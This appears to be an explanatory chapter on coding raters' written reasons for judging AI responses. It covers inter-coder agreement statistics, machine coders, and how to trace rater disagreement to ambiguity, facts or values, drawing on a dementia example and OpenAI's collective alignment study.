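A topic code records what a rater mentions but not the rater's *stance*, which is what they assert about that topic. In the dementia case, three raters might write "It's a lie", "It isn't really a lie, he's living in another year" and "It's a lie, but a kind one". All three mention honesty, but the first criticizes the response for dishonesty, the second denies that honesty is at stake, and the third accepts that it is but thinks kindness outweighs it. Coders who record only the topic would find honesty mentioned on both sides and learn nothing about why the raters disagreed.

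Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef recorded whether the clues in each reason pointed toward a real photograph, a synthetic one, both or neither. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how language models explain their preference between two versions of a text, uses a more detailed codebook. For every criterion in a rationale, coders record its direction for version A and version B separately and copy out one or two short phrases as evidence.

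Coders should not see the rater's verdict. The rationale "She's his daughter and he trusts her" could support either verdict, but a coder who knows that the rater objected will read it as an objection. The codes would then match the verdicts partly because the coder had used the verdicts to assign them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, hid people's choices from the coders who labeled their reasons for preferring one AI advisor over another. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), by contrast, the language model that coded the reasons had access to each person's choice of email.

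But rationales often reveal the rater's verdict. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a large collection of written preferences, about 92% of them contain a sentence naming the better response. The researchers separated that sentence from the rest of the explanation, and a developer could do the same and show coders only the rest. This won't hide the verdict in a rationale like "I object because it's a lie", but a coder is unlikely to misread that rationale.

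### Coding in duplicate and measuring agreement

Two coders should code the same rationales without consulting each other. If that is impractical, the second can code only a sample. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), one person coded every response and a second independently coded 10% of them.

The simplest measure of inter-coder agreement is the share of rationales on which the two coders gave the same answer, but they would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

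κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of the 20 rationales in the dementia case asserts that any lie damages him:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 5 | 2 |
| **First coder: no** | 1 | 12 |

Both coders say yes to 5 rationales and no to 12, so they agree on 17 of 20, and the observed agreement is 0.85. The first coder says yes to 7 rationales (0.35) and the second to 6 (0.30). If each had said yes at random at those rates, both would say yes 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105 of the time and both would say no 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.56, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.66. This means the coders' agreement is about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. Researchers commonly call that "substantial", but with only 20 rationales, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly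 0.3 to 1.

Cohen's kappa compares exactly two coders. Krippendorff's alpha also works with three or more coders, with coders who skipped some rationales, and with ordered scales, where small disagreements should count less than large ones. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, it is 0.67, almost the same as kappa.

Both measures become erratic when a code is rare. If the first coder gives the code "the daughter needs comfort too" to two of the 20 rationales and the second coder gives it to one other, they again agree on 17 of 20, but kappa is now −0.07, slightly worse than chance. If the second coder's single yes had matched one of the first coder's two, kappa would be 0.64. Similarly, on one question in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), kappa was 0.00 even though one coder said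 yes to all 100 items and the other to 98. For a rare code, it's better to publish the raw table and to collect more rationales that might contain the code before drawing any conclusion from it.

When coders can give a rationale several codes, researchers often measure agreement with Jaccard overlap instead of kappa. Jaccard overlap is the number of codes that both coders gave the rationale, divided by the number that at least one of them gave. It ignores codes that both coders left out but, unlike kappa, does not correct for chance, so an overlap of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.5 don't represent the same level of agreement.

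#### Settling differences

The coders should calculate agreement before they discuss anything, and keep their original codes. They can then settle each difference by talking it over, by asking a third coder or by following a rule fixed in advance. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) used three language models as coders. When they disagreed about how far a text showed the predicted kind of reasoning, the text got the lowest code, a rule that worked against the paper's own hypothesis.

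Differences between coders also show where the codebook is unclear. Suppose the two rationales that only the first coder ticked were both versions of "he has a right to the truth". The codebook doesn't cover whether violating someone's right counts as damaging him, so the coders have to decide, add the sentence as a near-hit or a near-miss, and recode everything. They should then test the new wording on fresh rationales, because they already know what they agreed about the old ones.

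Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how much revising coding instructions can improve agreement. All three, who were doctoral students, coded political texts using brief instructions and reached an alpha of about 0.27. After they wrote clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, alpha rose to 0.64. Familiarity may explain part of the gain, because they wrote the revision themselves and recoded the same texts. But most of the recent language models they tested also agreed with them more closely under the new instructions, and the models had no memory of the earlier round.

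### Counting reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference

A developer with a finished set of codes will want to report how often raters mention each consideration. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these rates can depend on the researchers' decisions. Nvidia had three to five annotators compare two AI responses for each task. Unless neither response was valid, the annotators had to choose one as slightly better, better or much better, and then justify the choice in a text box. The released data contain 24,698 justifications, averaging about four sentences or 100 words.

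Annotators had detailed guidelines that ranked instruction-following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. When these criteria conflicted, annotators were to favor the higher-ranked one. If two responses were otherwise tied, they were to prefer the shorter. Before choosing, they also scored each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Wang and colleagues then used two methods to look for those five attributes in the justifications. For each attribute, they picked out relevant words from the 500 most frequent, such as "accurate" and "wrong" for correctness, and counted the justifications containing any of them. They also asked a language model a yes-or-no question about whether each justification discussed the attribute.

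| Attribute | Keywords | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

The model's rates are about five to thirteen times the keyword rates. Keyword matching misses many comments because an annotator can write "Response 2 thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia" without using any word on the correctness list. The relative sizes are broadly similar under both methods, as Wang and colleagues observe, but the category annotators mention most is correctness by keyword and helpfulness by model.

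The wording of a code matters as much as the method. The same model labeled 61.4% of justifications as discussing "the correctness or completeness" of the responses, but only 16.0% as discussing how truthful the responses were, presumably because many annotators were writing about what a response left out. Someone who saw only the label "correctness" on a chart would probably conclude that annotators cared mostly about truth.

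The model found stylistic factors, such as friendliness or persuasiveness, in only 5.9% of the justifications, and sycophantic ones, such as agreeing with the user's stated beliefs, in 1.4%. Earlier research had found that these factors noticeably sway people's preferences. Wang and colleagues take the low rates as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But the guidelines may also have taught annotators which reasons to write down, and an annotator swayed by a response's friendliness could easily have cited its correctness instead. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from mention rates alone, but they can by varying a factor directly.

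The word counts are also less suited to studying splits between raters, because they used one justification per task, always from an annotator who agreed with the overall preference. That suits training a model on a clear signal, but it leaves out the minority's reasons and every task on which the annotators' preferences canceled out. In the dementia case, it would draw only on the 12 who accepted the message. The dataset also excludes unsafe content, so it contains few of the hard cases that divide raters on principle.

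Wang and colleagues tested whether the justifications helped to train reward models. A model trained to write a justification before naming the better response scored 88.1 on a standard benchmark. The same kind of model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0, and the best model of another type, trained on scores instead of text, reached 94.1. The researchers suspect that a model can work out why a response is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. They also caution that the dataset was small and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked. The result gives some reason not to assume that written reasons contain everything that went into a verdict. It doesn't show whether those reasons can help a person understand why raters disagreed.

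### Machine coders

Most large projects now use a language model for at least some of the coding. Models are cheap, and their codes change little from one run to the next. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) ran four models twice on the same texts in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, and each model's two sets of codes agreed with a kappa of at least 0.87.

Agreement between models and people varies a good deal more, but then so does agreement between people:

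| Study | Material | Between people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* | Wishes about AI | κ 0.49 | κ 0.55 |
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* | Moral verdicts | κ 0.59 | κ 0.41 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven easier tasks | Political texts | α 0.61 | α 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven harder tasks | Political texts | α 0.28 | α 0.29 to 0.44 |
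| Liu and colleagues | Teachers' messages to an AI, 72 codes | overlap 0.52 | overlap 0.30 |

The figures for Nakamura's tasks leave out the oldest of the 13 models, which did much worse. The three students also had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard.

Low agreement with human coders doesn't prove that a model codes badly. Liu and colleagues had an education expert compare pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing whether people or models had produced them. The expert preferred the human codes 51.5% of the time and the models' codes 48.5%, a difference well within chance. For several codes, the expert sided with the models even though the human coders had agreed with one another. This was one expert's judgment, and the messages were about teaching rather than morals, but it suggests that human codes shouldn't be assumed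 correct.

High agreement among language models doesn't show whether a person would draw the same distinctions when coding. Park and colleagues had three models apply 14 codes to 95 reasons, and the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96. But one of the three had written the codebook, so the definitions probably relied on distinctions that language models make easily.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In the photograph study, Tan and colleagues gave the task to four models from three companies. Accuracy on individual images was strongly correlated between models (0.66 to 0.84) but only weakly correlated between models and people (0.26 to 0.34). All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images, whereas independent errors at those rates would have produced an overlap of about 10%. A developer who treated unanimous agreement as proof would have accepted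 hundreds of synthetic images as real.

Something similar happens when models choose moral reasons. Machidon and colleagues asked people and models to judge short everyday scenarios and, when they judged something wrong, to pick the principles behind that judgment. The strongest models' choices overlapped by 0.69 with one another, compared with 0.42 between people and 0.35 between people and models. In one scenario, someone who should pay at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. The models were explaining their own verdicts, not coding anyone else's, and the people came from a pool of only five. Still, a model with this tendency might code a rater's narrow point about what a rule covers as moral disapproval. In the dementia case, that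 would make a dispute about wording look like one about values.

Coding with several models shows how much a mention rate depends on the choice of model, though it doesn't remove errors that all the models share. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026), nine models rated how much AI could help with various work tasks. The models ranked jobs similarly, but the share of British jobs that scored above the midpoint ranged from under 0.1% to 38% across models. The model in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* likewise assigned codes more freely than the human coder did, though nine of the ten most common values were the same. Comparisons, such as objectors mentioning honesty more than accepters do, are therefore safer to report than absolute rates, such as 40% of objectors mentioning it.

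It is sensible to have two people code a random sample of rationales before they see any machine output, and then to compare the model's coding with each person's, code by code. Seeing the model's results first can influence a coder. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, the main coder had seen them and reported becoming more alert to one category as a result. At least one of the two people should also have had no part in writing the model's instructions, since Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *The As-If Machine* that agreement was higher between their model and the rater who had written its prompt.

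People can spend the rest of their time on the rationales that the models code differently. Nakamura et al. found that models disagreed about three times as much on texts that split human coders as on texts the coders labeled unanimously. He et al. used such disagreements to repair a codebook for tutoring sessions. Experts labeled contested passages and explained their labels, and a model used their explanations to rewrite the codebook. Models using the new version matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a version that experts had refined over six months. But this method only finds passages on which models disagree, so the random sample is still needed to catch errors that all the models make.

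### Codes and writing habits

Even perfect coders can only label what raters wrote, and raters write in different ways. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who had each judged the same 500 pairs of sentences and explained every judgment. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used "I" and words like "might" more than the others. The researchers turned each judgment and its explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, removed as much of the sentence pair's own content as they could, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time when given the list for a single judgment and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time when given the average of 50 lists from the same annotator.

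The annotators also favored different labels, so the classifier was partly recognizing their judgments rather than their style. But a simpler classifier that used only features of the writing, such as length and vocabulary, still identified the annotator from one explanation about half the time. A second dataset, about paraphrases, showed the same pattern even more clearly.

Codes can reflect these habits. A rater who writes four sentences about everything will get more codes than one who writes six words, regardless of what either thinks about the father. A rater who always acknowledges the other side will seem torn on every case. If 3 of the 8 objectors in the dementia case write thoroughly, the objectors as a group will seem to have considered more than the 12 who accepted the message.

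If a developer collects several rationales from each rater, they can check whether a rater mentions honesty more often here than in other cases, which is more informative than whether the rater mentions it at all. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary labels, with a statistical model that separates a rater's stable tendencies from their reading of a particular item, the item's difficulty and momentary noise. Neither is possible with one rationale each from 20 strangers. In that case, comparing the main code in each rationale is safer than comparing the number of codes.

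## How can the codes locate the source of a split?

A developer who has coded the 20 rationales on the dementia message can count how many objectors and how many accepters raised each consideration. These counts alone don't explain the split, because a consideration explains all or part of it only if the two sides take opposing stances on that consideration and settling it shrinks the split. The developer can settle it by rewording the principle or by telling raters to take a disputed fact as given.

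Raters can disagree about something that has no bearing on their verdicts, so opposing stances alone don't show the source of a split. For example, they may disagree about whether the father's late wife would have approved of the message or hated it. If telling everyone what she would have thought leaves the count at 12 to 8, that disagreement didn't cause the split.

A shrinking split is not enough to locate the source either, because almost any change to a case will move a few raters. If the developer adds that the father's doctor suggested the message, some objectors may defer to the doctor, even though nobody had disagreed about what the doctor thought. The rationales can show whether raters take opposing stances, but the developer has to show raters a changed version of the case to find out whether the split shrinks.

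### Counting codes in the dementia case

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose this time that each of the 20 rationales has a single code:

| Code | 8 objections | 12 acceptances | Fisher's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lie damages him | 6 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| The truth would bring fresh grief | 0 | 8 | 0.005 |
| Honesty is owed regardless | 2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Generic ("Seems fine to me") | 0 | 4 | 0.12 |

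Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a contrast at least this uneven if the code were unrelated to the verdict. There are 38,760 ways to choose which six of the 20 raters write "any lie damages him", and in 28 of them all six are objectors, so the probability is 28/38,760, or about 0.0007. For "fresh grief", 495 of the 125,970 possible arrangements put all eight mentions among the acceptances, and another 97 produce results at least as improbable in the other direction, so the probability is about 0.005.

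Both codes are strongly associated with the verdict, but only "any lie damages him" looks like the source of the split. The principle forbids only deception that damages someone, so anyone who thinks every lie damages the father will conclude that the message breaks the principle. Most people who accept the message presumably read "damages" more narrowly. If so, the two sides disagree about what "damages" means, and the source of the split is ambiguity in the principle.

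No objector disputes that the truth would make the father mourn his wife all over again. An objector could accept this and still think that the lie damages him, or that he is owed honesty regardless. Research proving that people with dementia grieve afresh would therefore not contradict the objectors. The code is associated with acceptance simply because people who accept a message write down reasons for accepting it. Nearly any argument for a verdict will be more common among the people who gave that verdict, so a small p-value can't show whether the other side disputes the argument.

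Both sides may expect the father to grieve, but the accepters may give his grief more weight than the objectors do, which would be a difference in values. These rationales can't show whether they do, because no objector wrote about how much his grief should count. The weighing question, which asks for the best argument against the rater's verdict, might show this.

Ranking the codes by frequency would not locate the source of the split. "Fresh grief" is the most common code, with eight mentions out of 20. A developer who started there might spend weeks reading research on bereavement and dementia, and the next panel would still divide 12 to 8.

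Comparing how often codes appear can also miss a real dispute if coders record topics without stances. Suppose six accepters expected the father to settle and four objectors expected him to be frantic. A code for his afternoon would appear in half of the rationales on each side, so it would show no association with the verdict.

A developer who tests 20 codes at the usual threshold of 0.05 can expect up to one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of codes, which gives 0.0025. "Any lie damages him" would then pass and "fresh grief" would fail, but "fresh grief" would fail only because of the sample size. With twice as many raters in the same proportions, both codes would pass easily, even though the objectors still wouldn't dispute the father's grief.

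### Raters who don't mention a consideration

None of the 12 accepters wrote that a lie can be harmless. Eight wrote only about grief, and four wrote nothing specific. The developer has inferred from their verdicts that they read "damages" narrowly, but leaving a point out of a rationale doesn't mean rejecting it. People who write their own survey answers often give one reason even when they could give three.

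The four generic acceptances alone could undo the diagnosis. Suppose the developer goes back to those four raters and asks whether a lie damages the father even if he never finds out, and all four say yes. The contrast would then be 6 of 8 objectors against 4 of 12 accepters, and p would rise from 0.0007 to 0.17. The developer would also have to explain why four people who think the lie damages him accepted the message. They may have ignored the principle, or decided that sparing him grief justified some damage.

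The remedy is to collect every rater's stance on the main claims from both sides. After the open question, the form can ask whether the rater agrees, disagrees or is unsure about each of these:

- "A lie damages the father even if he never finds out."
- "Being told the truth would make him grieve again."

If 11 of the 12 accepters reject the claim about lies, the developer knows what their silence meant. If all eight objectors agree with the claim about grief, nobody disputes it.

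### Different reasons for the same verdict

The eight objectors reached the same verdict for two different reasons. Six based it on what counts as damage, and two thought the father was owed honesty regardless of the damage. Rewording the principle might satisfy the six, but the other two would still have no reason to change their view of the message.

The best evidence on how common this is comes from natural language inference, a task in which people read two sentences and say whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. *LiTEx* (2025) sorted people's explanations for 1,002 sentence pairs into eight categories, such as word meaning, missing information and everyday knowledge. Each pair had one label and three explanations, and on 61.2% of the pairs the explanations fell into more than one category. For example, one person explained a label by saying that people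 don't usually wear a sweatshirt and a tank top together, and another by saying that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

However, the people who wrote those explanations were given a label that a majority had already chosen. The 61.2% therefore measures how many ways there are to defend a label, which may differ from how many reasons people had for choosing it.

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked people to explain their own labels. Their dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations for 122 sentence pairs, with at least ten for each pair. They found that some people chose the same label for different reasons.

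Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the LiveNLI explanations into the *LiTEx* categories and compared four annotators who had labeled many of the same sentence pairs. When all four chose the same label, any two of their explanations fell into the same category 62% of the time, compared with 60% when they split two against two. Each group had only about 25 sentence pairs, so the figures are rough, but agreeing on a label seems to have made these annotators hardly any more likely to give the same type of reason. The link was stronger in a second dataset, where the figures were 76% and 56%.

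Hong and colleagues also found people who gave the same reason for different labels. In one text, an author began with some hunches about how agencies are managed, and annotators had to judge the claim that those hunches were unrealistic. One annotator noted that the text doesn't say how plausible the hunches were and chose "neutral". Another wrote, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic," and chose "contradiction". Both noticed the same gap in the text but disagreed about which label to give a claim that the text doesn't mention. Clearer instructions could settle that.

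Something similar could happen with the dementia message if two raters both write that the lie does the father a little damage. One might object to the lie because the principle forbids damage, while the other accepts it because they are sure the principle means serious damage. Their codes and stances would match, so the developer would find no dispute in the table. But the raters disagree about how serious damage must be before the principle forbids it. Neither rater mentioned that threshold, and it isn't in the principle. When coders find the same reason on both sides, it is worth asking those raters how they got from the reason to the verdict.

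### Rewording the principle

The codes let the developer make a prediction. If all six objectors who wrote "any lie damages him" objected for that reason, a principle that excludes comforting lies should win them over and leave about two objectors in 20. The developer should write this prediction down before running the test, because almost any result can seem to fit a diagnosis afterwards.

Suppose the developer adds the sentence "A comforting untruth does not count as damage" and shows the case to 20 new raters. New raters are better than the original ones, who may remember their verdicts and feel obliged to defend them. The new group splits 17 to 3.

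That is close to the prediction, but it is weak evidence. Comparing 17 to 3 with the original 12 to 8 gives a p-value of about 0.16, which means that if the new wording made no difference, two groups this small would still differ by at least this much about one time in six. The developer would need roughly 47 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 60% to 85%.

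The developer should also run a new group with the old wording at the same time, since the case drew attention only because it had split. If 75% of all potential raters would accept a message, a panel of 20 has about a 10% chance of producing 12 acceptances or fewer. A developer who screens hundreds of messages for splits will pick up many cases like that, and second panels for those messages will tend to agree more even if the wording stays the same.

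Even a large, reliable drop in objections could mean either that raters now approve of the response or that they are only applying the added sentence. That sentence practically decides the case, so conscientious raters will pass the response whatever they think of it. It helps to ask raters separately whether the response follows the principle and whether it is a good response. If only 3 in 20 say that it breaks the principle but 8 in 20 still call it a bad response, the developer has made the rule clear but has not settled whether it is the right one.

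Researchers could also reword the principle in the opposite direction, telling another group that any deception counts as damage. If raters were applying the principle and disagreed only about what "damage" means, most of this group should say that the message breaks it. If the group still splits about 12 to 8, its members were probably judging the message by their own standards, and the six objectors may have mentioned damage only because the word was in the principle.

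The developer should then read the three remaining objections. If the raters wrote that honesty is owed regardless, the objections fit the original coding. If they wrote that the father will be frantic by evening, the apparent dispute over "damages" may have been a dispute over facts.

#### Unclear rules in other work

Experts also disagree when instructions leave something out. *From Dissonance to Insights* had two specialists in human rights law highlight the facts relevant to each alleged violation in 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their highlights matched poorly, with an average kappa of 0.24 across 76 pairs of a case and an alleged violation. The lawyers said they had needed to know whether each allegation was main or secondary. Average kappa was only 0.09 for allegations missing from the court's database, which the researchers took to be secondary, and 0.28 for the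 rest. It was also lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial. That article has many parts, and the lawyers did not know which one a case involved.

Underspecified instructions are a plausible explanation, and the lawyers themselves proposed it. But the researchers didn't test this by supplying the missing details and measuring agreement again. The paper also reports that when the lawyers predicted different outcomes, their highlights matched better, but its definition of that variable implies the reverse, so that finding shouldn't be relied on.

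*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) uses disagreements between workers to find what the instructions should have covered. The paper argues that writing complete guidelines is often impractical even for simple concepts, and that screening out careless workers doesn't help when honest ones read incomplete guidelines differently. Workers explain their labels on the items they disagree about and sort similar items into groups. The person who commissioned the work then decides how to label each group. A developer could do the same with lies told to third parties. Raters might put comforting messages to people with dementia in one group and lies meant to get someone's signature in another. The developer could then rule on each group without needing one definition of "damages" that covers them all.

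### Stipulating the facts

Disputed facts call for a similar test. Suppose the codes had instead shown five objectors predicting that the father would be frantic and seven accepters predicting that he would be calm. The developer could show the case to three new groups:

1. One group reads the original case.
2. Another also reads: "She has sent messages like this before. Each time he was calm and forgot about it within the hour."
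3. A third also reads: "She has sent messages like this before. Each time he waited at the window and was frantic by evening."

If different predictions caused the split, nearly all raters should accept the message in the calm version and object to it in the frantic one. If all three groups still split about 12 to 8, the predictions didn't cause it, no matter how many raters wrote them down.

This test works only alongside the codes. Even if nearly all raters object to a message that makes the father frantic, they might all have expected him to stay calm and split over something else. To show that they disagreed about how he would react, the developer needs their original rationales or their answers to a direct question.

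The added fact, like the factual question on the form, should avoid the word "harm". "He was calm", for example, describes something the daughter could see. A description of earlier occasions is also more believable than an assumption about the future. Some raters will still doubt the added fact, so the form should ask at the end what they think would really happen. A rater who reads that the father was calm and still expects him to be frantic hasn't taken the fact as given.

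The developer can test "fresh grief" in the same way, by adding that the father has wept each time someone told him the truth. No objector disputed that he would grieve, so the developer can expect the split to stay much as it was. If objections fall sharply, some of the objectors who didn't mention grief must have doubted that he would grieve, or hadn't thought about it.

#### What ratings alone can separate

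Chen and Zhang's *Judgment Sieve* is the closest published test of matching a remedy to a source, but it didn't use written reasons. Each of its 150 raters marked a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. The average width of the ranges measured how unsure individual raters were, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. To measure disagreement, they calculated how much of one rater's range lay inside another's and subtracted the overlap expected by chance, which equals the width of the other rater's range.

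Suppose one rater marks a range of 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another marks 0.7 to 0.9. Both are fairly sure, with ranges 0.2 wide, but the ranges don't overlap, so their agreement is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, which is worse than chance. If both had marked 0.2 to 0.8, they would be much less sure, with ranges 0.6 wide, but the ranges would overlap completely and their agreement would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

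Extra context made unsure raters surer but didn't significantly reduce disagreement between raters. Guidelines written after discussion did reduce disagreement, but they didn't make individual raters significantly surer overall, and they made them less sure about the word pairs that people disagreed about most. Many of the guidelines were also too narrow to help with other cases, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic."

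In the dementia case, most raters are probably sure of their verdicts, so their ranges would be narrow and far apart. This method would send the case to discussion regardless of whether the raters differed over the word "damages", the father's afternoon or the importance of honesty.

### When the split remains

Suppose the developer has clarified the principle, stipulated the disputed facts and checked that raters can describe the case correctly, but 8 of 20 raters still object. Differing values are then the most likely source, provided the developer has found every disputed fact. Some objectors may expect the father to stop trusting his daughter, or expect an assistant that writes kind lies to write cruel ones for someone else. If those predictions aren't on the form, objections based on them will look like differences in values.

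The evidence that a split comes from values is stronger when the remaining objectors accept the other side's facts and still object. "Even if he's calm and never finds out, he should be told the truth" is good evidence because the rater has considered the best outcome and rejected it. "It's just wrong" is weaker evidence because a rater could write it for almost any reason.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements survive discussion. They recruited 316 MTurk workers for two tasks, deciding whether product reviews were sarcastic and deciding whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. They formed groups of three with one dissenter each. After two rounds of online discussion, each member privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". Members also picked the sources of their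 disagreement from six preset options.

Groups were less likely to reach agreement when their members called the case subjective. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high in a group where everybody picked that option as in one where nobody did. For "fuzzy definition" and "contradictory evidence", the same comparison gave odds less than a quarter as high.

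The result for subjective cases fits the idea that differences in values and taste remain after discussion. But workers picked these sources after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it.

The result for fuzzy definitions is more useful to a developer. These groups could argue about what "sarcastic" meant but had no power to decide it, and some of them complained that the instructions didn't define it. The other task supplied definitions, and one worker explained an agreement by saying, "We were able to refer to the definition of LivedIn." An ambiguity can look like a permanent disagreement until someone with authority over the wording fixes it. If raters argue about the dementia message for an hour without agreeing, the developer should try rewording the principle before concluding that their values differ.

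### Who says why the raters disagreed?

Researchers who sort disagreements by source don't always ask the people who disagreed. The ten causes in *Diverging Preferences*, for example, come from the researchers' own reading of 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each dataset. They fall into four classes, and a disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
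|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Underspecified requests are a form of ambiguity. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduced itself as a database and the other showed a command prompt, and both were reasonable readings. Disagreements over style are mostly matters of taste, which belong with values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from people's individual preferences and fewer from annotator error.

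An analyst can see how two responses differ without knowing which difference mattered to the raters. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got one response of 356 words and another of 53. Length is the obvious difference, but the short response said that the answer depends on the recipient's taste, and some raters may have liked or disliked it for that. To find out, researchers could cut the long response to 53 words while keeping its advice, and see whether raters still disagreed.

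Research on natural language inference gives some idea of how well analysts can guess raters' reasons. In 2022, Jiang and de Marneffe published a list of reasons why people label sentence pairs differently, based on their own reading of the pairs. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), an early account of LiveNLI, compared that list with the reasons annotators gave. The list included most but not all of the annotators' reasons. Analysts would probably miss more on the dementia case, because raters can draw on their own experience of dementia and of being lied to, which isn't in the text.

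Schaekermann and colleagues asked the people who disagreed, but had them choose from a list of explanations such as "Other people may have different definitions" of sarcasm in mind. A worker who ticks that option is guessing about other people, as an analyst would be. These guesses also seem to change after discussion. On the places task, 49% of workers who were asked for a source before discussion blamed missing context, compared with 24% afterward. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first question went only to workers who expected disagreement and the second to those who had disagreed. Still, a developer who wants raters to explain their own split should probably let them read the other side's reasons first.

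*Revolt* and LiveNLI used people's explanations of their own labels. In *Crowd vs. expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) used workers' rationales to study why the workers and expert assessors disagreed about which web pages were relevant to a search. These studies are better examples for a developer to follow, although their judgments were much simpler than those about AI behavior.

Newer studies have looked for the source of disagreements without collecting anyone's reasons. Nakamura and colleagues found that the same texts tended to divide both language models and human coders, and inferred that the texts or the codebook were ambiguous. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that each pair of language models it tested gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of samples, and argues that developers need better tools for finding out why annotators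 disagree. In their survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens report that researchers have paid little attention to disagreements caused by features of the task, such as its framing. They add that when models explain how annotators differ, researchers seldom check those explanations against what the annotators do.

None of these studies coded raters' own reasons for judging AI responses and then changed the wording or the facts to see whether the split shrank. This test would need only about 140 new raters to detect a change as large as the one in the dementia case, with 47 reading the original case, 47 a version with the principle reworded and 47 a version with the fact stipulated.

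## How did OpenAI use participants' reasons to revise its rules for models?

In August 2025, OpenAI published a study in which it used raters' written reasons to revise its rules for models, the Model Spec. It called this work collective alignment. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people that informed some of the changes made that February. OpenAI described the August study in more detail and released the answers as a dataset, CA-1, so outsiders can see what the reasons contributed.

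The 1,012 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI showed them invented requests, such as "Should people stop eating beef in the world", that touched on the more contestable rules in its Model Spec. Participants didn't read the Model Spec itself. Each request came with four responses, which AI models wrote mostly to represent different opinions. Each participant judged at least five requests, and an average of 17 people judged each request.

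According to the dataset's official page on Hugging Face, participants first flagged any of the four responses they found unacceptable and explained why. They then ranked the responses by their own preferences and again by what would be best for the world, explaining each ranking. Finally, they rated prewritten criteria for a good response and could write their own. The median task took about 22 minutes.

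Participants always explained their choices after making them, so some explanations may be after-the-fact justifications. Asking for two rankings was still a good idea, because a rater who is asked only "which response is better?" has to guess whether to answer for themselves or for everyone.

### Comparing the crowd with the Model Spec

The participants hadn't read the Spec, so OpenAI measured their agreement with it indirectly. It had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four responses according to the Spec, and called this model the Model Spec Ranker. Participants' rankings matched the ranker's about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, as OpenAI's later work did, random rankings would have matched 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and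 criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

A gap can mean that people disagree with the Spec or that the ranker misread it. OpenAI's example is the instruction that a model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could lead to quite different rankings depending on how the ranker interprets it. In the stress-testing study, three AI models used the Spec to judge responses and agreed only moderately, so a different ranker might well have found gaps elsewhere.

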